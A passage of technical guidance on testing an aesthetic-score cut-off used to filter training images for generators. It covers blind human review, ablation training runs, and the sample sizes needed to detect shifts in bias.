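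Human reviewers should then look at images just above and below the cut-off, without seeing the scores, and judge whether each is a good example of its kind. If the scorer treats all media alike, images with the same score should be about equally acceptable. Suppose reviewers accept 75% of the posters scoring between 4.4 and 4.5, but only 45% of the photographs. This suggests the cut-off is stricter for posters than for photographs. With 200 images of each, the 30-point gap has a margin of error of about 9 points. The reviewers should include people who know the medium, and the developer should record each person's votes as well as the average.

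Training small generators is the most expensive test, so it makes sense only for cut-offs that pass the others. The developer trains one generator on the filtered images, one on a random set of the same size and one on the whole pool, keeping captions, training steps and all other filters the same. Comparing the first two shows whether the scorer chose better images than random selection. Comparing the first and third shows whether the better images make up for having fewer of them. Each version needs at least three training runs, as in VidaForge, because results vary from run to run.

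Some test prompts should leave the style and people's appearance unspecified, to show each generator's defaults. Others should ask for styles that the scorer rates low, to show whether the filtered generator can still produce them. Human raters should judge the results, to avoid the circularity described earlier. Detecting small changes takes many pictures. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 34% in the share of women among pictures of doctors, the developer needs about 2,100 pictures from each generator. Variation between training runs would raise that number.

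The developer should also keep the web addresses and scores of the rejected images, so it can lower the cut-off later without scraping the web again.
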